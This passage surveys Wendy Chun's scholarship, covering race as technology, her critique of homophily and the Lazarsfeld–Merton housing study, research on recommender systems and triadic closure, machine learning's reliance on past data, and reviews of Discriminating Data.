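Chun had already put practice before knowledge in her work on race. In 2009 she and Lynne Joyrich, a television scholar at Brown, edited an issue of the film and media journal *Camera Obscura* called "Race and/as Technology". Chun wrote in her introduction that the phrase moves attention "from the what of race to the how of race". She asked what people use race to do, whereas scholars had long argued over whether it is biological or cultural.

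Homer Plessy's case shows the difference between asking what race is and asking what it does. In 1892 Plessy, who looked white, sat in a whites-only railway carriage in Louisiana and had to tell the conductor that he was not white before anyone would arrest him. Someone asking what Plessy's race was would examine his ancestry and complexion, while someone asking what race did would examine the law, the conductor and the two carriages. Together, these produced a sharp division that nobody could see by looking at him.

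Chun borrowed part of her idea of technology from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who argued that modern technology makes the world appear as a stock of resources. Slavery and eugenics treated people as such resources. But a tool can have more than one use, and Chun wanted to know whether people could use race against those who created it. Her main example was Greg Pak's film *Robot Stories* (2003), which uses the stereotype of Asians as robotic to tell stories about love and loss.

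Other scholars also described race as a technology, including Beth Coleman in "Race as Technology", an essay in the same issue, and the philosopher Falguni Sheth, who had drawn on Heidegger to do so in 2004. Chun's essay reached a wider readership in 2012, when Lisa Nakamura and Peter Chow-White reprinted it in *Race After the Internet*. In the same volume, Tara McPherson compared the operating system UNIX, built from small, separate parts, with the ways Americans of the 1960s kept questions of race apart from other questions. Her comparison does not show that either influenced the other.

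The best-known later book is *Race After Technology* (2019) by Ruha Benjamin, a sociologist at Princeton. Benjamin writes that "race itself is a kind of technology", designed by people to divide and rank others, who often put it to their own uses. Both ideas match Chun's position in 2009. However, the wording is just as close to Coleman's, and the phrase had circulated for a decade, so the credit belongs to the *Camera Obscura* issue more than to Chun alone.

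Benjamin applied the idea to particular products. She coined the term "New Jim Code" for technologies that reproduce old inequalities while appearing more neutral than the people they replace. One of her examples is a beauty contest judged by software, in which nearly all the winners were white. Examples like this let readers use the argument without knowing Heidegger, which probably helped it reach a much wider audience than the 2009 issue had.

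### Teaching at Brown

Chun worked out several of these ideas among colleagues and students in Brown's Department of Modern Culture and Media, where Joyrich also taught. In 2013 she organised a conference there called "Habits of Living", three years before she published her book on habit.

Her most lasting contribution to teaching from these years is probably *New Media, Old Media*, a reader that she first edited with Thomas Keenan in 2005. It sets essays on film and archives beside essays on the internet. Chun's introduction questions the phrase "new media", a doubt that became the starting point of *Updating to Remain the Same*. Students who start with the reader learn to ask who is calling a medium new, and why, before asking what it can do.

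Anna Watkins Fisher joined Chun and Keenan as an editor for the second edition in 2015. Fisher earned her doctorate in the same department and later published *The Play in the System* (2020), about artists who work like parasites inside institutions they cannot leave. Editing the reader together is good evidence that Fisher and Chun worked closely, but neither that nor their shared department shows that Chun supervised Fisher's thesis.

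Chun's books also reach students elsewhere. TIFF's *Wendy Chun on Habitual New Media* records a discussion of her 2016 book with students and teachers from several levels of higher education. In 2026, a Bryn Mawr College course site held a copy of the book's introduction.

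## 2018 to 2026: homophily, machine learning and the institute at Simon Fraser

In *Updating to Remain the Same*, Chun used homophily to answer the claim that obesity spreads between friends. Two years later, she criticized the concept itself in "Queerying Homophily", her chapter of the short book *Pattern Discrimination* (Apprich, Chun and colleagues, 2018). She argued that network scientists help create the sorting they claim to describe.

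Network scientists reduce relations to points and links, such as users and friendships. They decide what counts as each, then look for a mathematical model that reproduces the pattern. Chun objects that the model only has to match this simplification. If landlords on a street refuse black tenants, the neighbours who become friends there will be white, but the landlords do not appear among the points and links, so the pattern looks like personal taste. In 2001, Miller McPherson, Lynn Smith-Lovin and James Cook published the standard review of research on homophily. They called race and ethnicity the biggest divide in American social networks, and gave causes ranging from geography and family to habits of thought. Chun noticed that their list left out racism and discrimination.

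She also shows how a model's assumption can reappear as its finding. Damon Centola and his colleagues asked why globalisation does not produce a single world culture. In their simulation, neighbours with no cultural trait in common could drop their tie and form another elsewhere, and the population settled into separate cultural groups. Chun comments that homophily as a starting point "cooks the ending point it discovers". She is right that such a simulation cannot show why real people cut ties, though it can show what would follow if they did so because they had no trait in common.

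The same distinction helps in assessing Chun's criticism of her best-known target, the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Schelling placed two kinds of coin at random on a grid and moved any coin that had too few of its own kind nearby. The grid became segregated even when his rule allowed every coin to stay in a local minority. Chun replies that American cities never started at random, because government programmes had made it almost impossible for black families to buy homes in many districts. Schelling had said that he was leaving out organised action and economics. He showed that mild preferences can be enough to segregate a city, and Chun's objection applies to anyone who concludes that such preferences were enough to segregate Chicago or Detroit.

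The boldest part of Chun's claim is that predictions change the people they are about. Chicago's police kept a "heat list" of residents a program had marked as likely to kill or be killed, partly because of who they knew. Homicides did not fall, but people on the list were 2.88 times as likely as similar people off it to be arrested for a shooting. This is good evidence that a list can lead to arrests, but weaker evidence that friend suggestions change people, since users can ignore them.

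Chun goes too far when she says that network science seems to make conflict impossible to model. David Easley and Jon Kleinberg's *Networks, Crowds, and Markets* (2010), the textbook she quotes most, has a chapter on both hostile and friendly ties.

### The housing study and the institute

The Columbia sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton introduced the word "homophily" in a 1954 essay on friendship. Chun and several colleagues went back to the papers behind the essay and published their findings in *Homophily* (Kurgan, Brawley and colleagues, 2019) and *Living In/difference, or How to Imagine Ambi-valent Networks* (Albrecht, Chun and Kurgan, 2021).

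The evidence came from Addison Terrace, a public housing project in Pittsburgh where about half the residents were black and half white, mostly in separate buildings. In the late 1940s, Merton's team asked someone in almost every household more than a hundred questions. For the 1954 essay, Lazarsfeld and Merton used two questions about race and one about friends. In their terms, "liberal" residents thought that black and white people should live together in housing projects and that the two groups got along at Addison Terrace. "Illiberal" residents thought neither. "Ambivalent" residents opposed mixed housing but thought the two groups got along.

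Of the white residents, 34 per cent were liberal, 45 per cent ambivalent and 21 per cent illiberal, while 88 per cent of the black residents were liberal. Lazarsfeld and Merton left the black residents out of their analysis of friendship and values, explaining in a footnote that too few of those with friends in the project were illiberal or ambivalent to allow a comparison. They concluded from the white residents' answers that people tend to choose friends who share their values. Liberals had liberal friends 43 per cent more often than chance would predict, and illiberals had illiberal friends 30 per cent more often.

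The exclusion was therefore never a secret, but Albrecht and colleagues use the archive to show how little evidence remained. The illiberals' 30 per cent came from 12 friendships, where chance predicted 9. In an unpublished report, Merton and his co-authors Patricia Salter West and Marie Jahoda had warned that fewer than 15 friendships could not give a reliable estimate. Lazarsfeld and Merton admitted in the essay itself that this result was not statistically significant. Some of the numbers they had thought too small to use for black residents were larger than those they used for white residents.

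Their reason for the exclusion was partly sound, since it is hard to compare friendships across opinions in a group that mostly agrees. But they could have analysed all the residents together, and the archive contains no table that combines them. Roughly six in ten residents of the whole project were liberal, judging by the published percentages. An essay that started from this figure would have described a place where most people approved of living together.

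The unpublished report was also more careful about homophily in general. Merton, West and Jahoda wrote that it is "not a fixed tendency" and that it appears under social conditions that discourage a sense of community. Kurgan and colleagues point out that there were more friendships across the three groups of white residents than within them. West and Jahoda, who seem to have led the fieldwork, also published a finding in 1951 that people who had already lived in mixed housing expected less conflict from it. Preferences about neighbours were partly a result of segregation, so they could not fully explain it.

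Albrecht and colleagues are less convincing when they propose an alternative. They suggest that indifference allowed the residents to live side by side, and note that 60 per cent thought race relations had stayed about the same since they moved in. But the white "ambivalents", whom they want to recover from the 1954 essay, by definition opposed mixed housing. Some residents may also have given bland answers because they distrusted the interviewers, a possibility the researchers raise themselves. The article's network diagrams do not settle the matter, because the cards recording who was friends with whom are lost and the researchers assigned friendships at random.

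The archive also does not show that the 1954 concept shaped Facebook. Kurgan and colleagues trace today's echo chambers back to that concept, but an engineer who has read no sociology may suggest friends of friends simply because users accept them. A weak founding study does not discredit the many later ones, and Kurgan and colleagues had counted 1,777 academic papers on homophily by 2019. The archive does undermine the habit of citing Lazarsfeld and Merton as though they had discovered a law.

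The archive work is also a good example of what Chun's Digital Democracies Institute does. The 2021 article lists its three authors alphabetically. The first, Carina Albrecht, was then a doctoral student in communication at Simon Fraser and a researcher at the institute. Laura Kurgan, an architecture professor at Columbia, directs its Center for Spatial Research, which collaborated on the project. Chun's Canada 150 chair and the institute funded the project, and three more researchers did the early work in the archive. The Mellon Foundation, an American funder of the humanities, supports the institute's larger Data Fluencies project, which shares its name with Chun's forthcoming co-written book.

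### What a designer can choose

An example shows what it means to call homophily a design choice. Suppose a user of a social network has ten ties, six to people in her own group and four to people outside it, and a recommender system, the software that suggests people to her, adds five more. Her preferences stay the same, but the mix of her ties depends on how the designers set up the system. If it suggests only similar people, 11 of her 15 ties, or 73 per cent, will be in-group. If it copies her existing ratio, the share stays at 60 per cent. If it picks at random from two groups of equal size, she can expect about 57 per cent.

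This does not show how much of the sorting in real networks comes from designers. Chun knew that some network scientists had studied its causes. In 2010, Andreas Wimmer and Kevin Lewis examined the Facebook pages of an entire college cohort of 1,640 students. They found that much of what looked like a preference for one's own race had other causes. Students from the same country of origin became friends, as did students with similar backgrounds and tastes, and people tended to return friendships or befriend their friends' friends. Chun welcomed this work but replied that it still assumed homophily, only among smaller groups. Her reply is a little unfair, since returning a friendship is not a preference for similar people.

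Network scientists have continued to work on the problem. *Unveiling homophily beyond the pool of opportunities* (2024) distinguishes "choice homophily", which comes from personal preference, from "outcome homophily", the similarity that researchers observe. It criticizes existing methods for not properly accounting for whom people had a chance to meet. Chun makes the same criticism in political terms when she says that researchers mistake the effects of institutions for individual choice.

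Abebe, Immorlica and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effect of Triadic Closure on Network Segregation*, are closer to the view Chun attacks. They call homophily a "pervasive and organic force" and cite Lazarsfeld and Merton among the evidence that it is robust. They do not cite Chun, although Kleinberg, whose textbook she had criticised at length four years earlier, is a co-author. But they do test a belief she and her colleagues held about triadic closure, the tendency of two people with a friend in common to become friends. Chun thought that it strengthens homophily, especially when Facebook builds it into its suggestions, and Kurgan and colleagues wrote that it reinforces the existing structure of a segregated network.

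Abebe and colleagues proved that, in a standard model of a large network, the opposite is true. Suppose there are two equal groups and everyone has 80 per cent of their ties inside their own group. A friend of a friend is in your group if both steps stay inside it (64 per cent of the time) or both cross over (4 per cent). About 68 per cent of these suggestions are therefore in-group, compared with 80 per cent of existing ties, so the network slowly becomes more mixed. Random suggestions would mix it faster, because only 50 per cent would be in-group. For the user with six in-group ties out of ten, the same calculation gives about 57 per cent in-group ties after five new ones, almost the same as with random suggestions.

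The proof assumes that every pair of people with a friend in common is equally likely to connect. An earlier study found the opposite result, which Abebe and colleagues explain by noting that its model favoured similar pairs at this step. A platform that ranks friends of friends by similarity could do the same. Chun was therefore wrong to treat triadic closure as a cause of segregation in itself, but the result strengthens her wider point that the outcome depends on the rule a designer adopts. The effect may also be small. In a network of more than 1.5 million research papers linked by citations, Abebe and colleagues attributed only 3 to 5 per cent of the mixing between fields to triadic closure.

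*Link recommendations* (Ferrara, Karimi and colleagues, 2022) compared five real recommendation methods on artificial networks. Most of the networks had 1,000 members, 30 per cent of them in a minority. In each of 30 rounds, every member accepted one suggestion and dropped one existing tie at random. None of the methods used information about group membership. All five made the networks more tightly knit, and all but one tended to suggest people who were already popular. The effect on the minority's share of the most prominent positions depended on the method, the minority's size and how strongly each group had preferred its own members at the start.

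The methods could make minorities less visible, especially when both groups preferred to link to each other, which is the reverse of homophily. This result is awkward for Chun because she and her colleagues had asked what would happen if platforms encouraged ties between different people. It suggests that such ties alone would not protect a minority. Ferrara's doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), reprints the study and adds that algorithms "do not merely describe the world; they shape it", which resembles the argument of "Queerying Homophily". This view was common by 2026, so the resemblance is not evidence that Ferrara took it from Chun.

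### Machine learning and the past

In *Programmed Visions*, Chun had argued that people trust stored data to predict the future. In the 2018 chapter she applied this to machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in old records and uses them to judge new cases. She quoted a popular tweet calling machine learning "money laundering for bias". In *Discriminating Data* (2021) she generalized the argument. Engineers can remove racial categories from their data and even correct some of the records, but prejudice also enters through the way they make and test predictions. In a passage Galloway quotes in *Big Bro*, she writes that successful correlations bring present and future into line with "a highly curated past".

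Suppose a company trains two programs on its past hiring decisions and tests them on 200 decisions held out from the training data. In 30 of the 200, the company wrongly rejected a good applicant. The first program matches 180 of the company's decisions, including some of the wrongful rejections, and scores 90 per cent. The second corrects all 30 wrongful rejections and matches the other 170 decisions. Every decision it makes is right, but it scores only 85 per cent, so an engineer who trusts the score will choose the first program.

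The company could test the program by whether the people it recommends do well in the job, rather than by whether it agrees with the old managers. This would be a better test, but the 30 rejected applicants never got the job, so the company has no record of how they would have done. It would have to hire some people against the program's advice, or find out how rejected applicants did elsewhere. Even then, the performance ratings might come from the managers who made the original mistakes.

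Mathematics provides a stronger reply to Chun, because it shows that her general claim that machine learning must repeat the past is false. Developers can train a system by rewarding it for proofs that a separate program has checked line by line, and in 2026 AI systems proved theorems that no human had proved. Their training included a great deal of old human writing, but a proof passed only if it was correct, regardless of what earlier mathematicians had believed.

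It is still true, more narrowly, that a program trained and tested on records of human decisions will score best when it repeats those decisions, including the unjust ones. This applies to much of what worried Chun, such as hiring, policing and credit, where nobody has anything like a proof checker. She compares such programs with climate models, which scientists use to warn of a future that people can still prevent. She does not conclude that people should throw the programs away. Bea Wohl, in a 2024 review also titled *Discriminating Data*, draws the practical lesson that companies should use models to improve how they hire now instead of using them to determine the future. The program that scored 90 per cent would help with this because it describes precisely how the company had been treating applicants.

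Chun also links the method's history to eugenics. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed correlation and linear regression in Victorian Britain, were leading eugenicists who wanted to improve the population by controlling who had children. The history is sound, but it does not show that correlation is eugenic. Astronomers were fitting lines to data decades before Galton, and public health researchers use the same mathematics to expose racial inequality. Chun's better argument is that eugenicists and many data analysts both use past differences between groups to predict what members of those groups will do.

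### Reviews of *Discriminating Data*

David Beer, a sociologist at the University of York, was the most enthusiastic early reviewer. In the LSE Review of Books in November 2021, he called it "perhaps the most telling book yet on the topic". He noted that scholars in critical data studies already accepted one of its main claims, that correlations help produce the behaviour they predict. He thought Chun had revived the idea by connecting it to a wider set of practices.

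Chun thinks majorities can now form when angry minorities, each with its own grievance, unite against a supposed mainstream. She calls this "reverse hegemony"; hegemony usually means that various minorities accept a dominant view of the world. Beer found the idea plausible but could not tell whether reverse hegemony results from the data systems Chun describes elsewhere or helps them work.

Galloway, who had earlier disagreed with Chun about source code, made the same criticism more forcefully. He admired her engagement with statistics and clustering methods as well as large ideas, but thought she still relied on an old view of power, in which Big Brother imposes a norm and people who are different resist it. Chun herself describes how technology companies turned rebellion into a selling point, so it is odd that she ends by putting her hopes in difference. Galloway called the book a "moral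 tale" about good and bad kinds of difference, and asked how readers are supposed to tell them apart. He also criticized her for giving only a few pages to alternatives. This is the most serious criticism of the book's politics, though it does not affect her account of how prediction works.

Amanda Furiasse discussed the book in relation to medicine in *The Banality of Big Data* (2022), written for *Digital Humanities Quarterly*. Drug companies increasingly study the effects of medicines after approval, which in her view turns the public into research subjects. She found Chun's parallel with eugenics persuasive but doubted that critical awareness would be enough, and wanted to hold executives morally responsible for decisions they base on data. Her main example, the painkiller OxyContin, concerns drug regulation more than prediction, but it raises the question of who should answer for the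 harm, which Galloway and Beer do not ask.

Wohl thought the book went back to founding concepts, whereas *Race After Technology* and other well-known critiques collected recent cases. She considered it essential for anyone developing a theory of resistance to these systems, but would not recommend it as an introduction to the subject.
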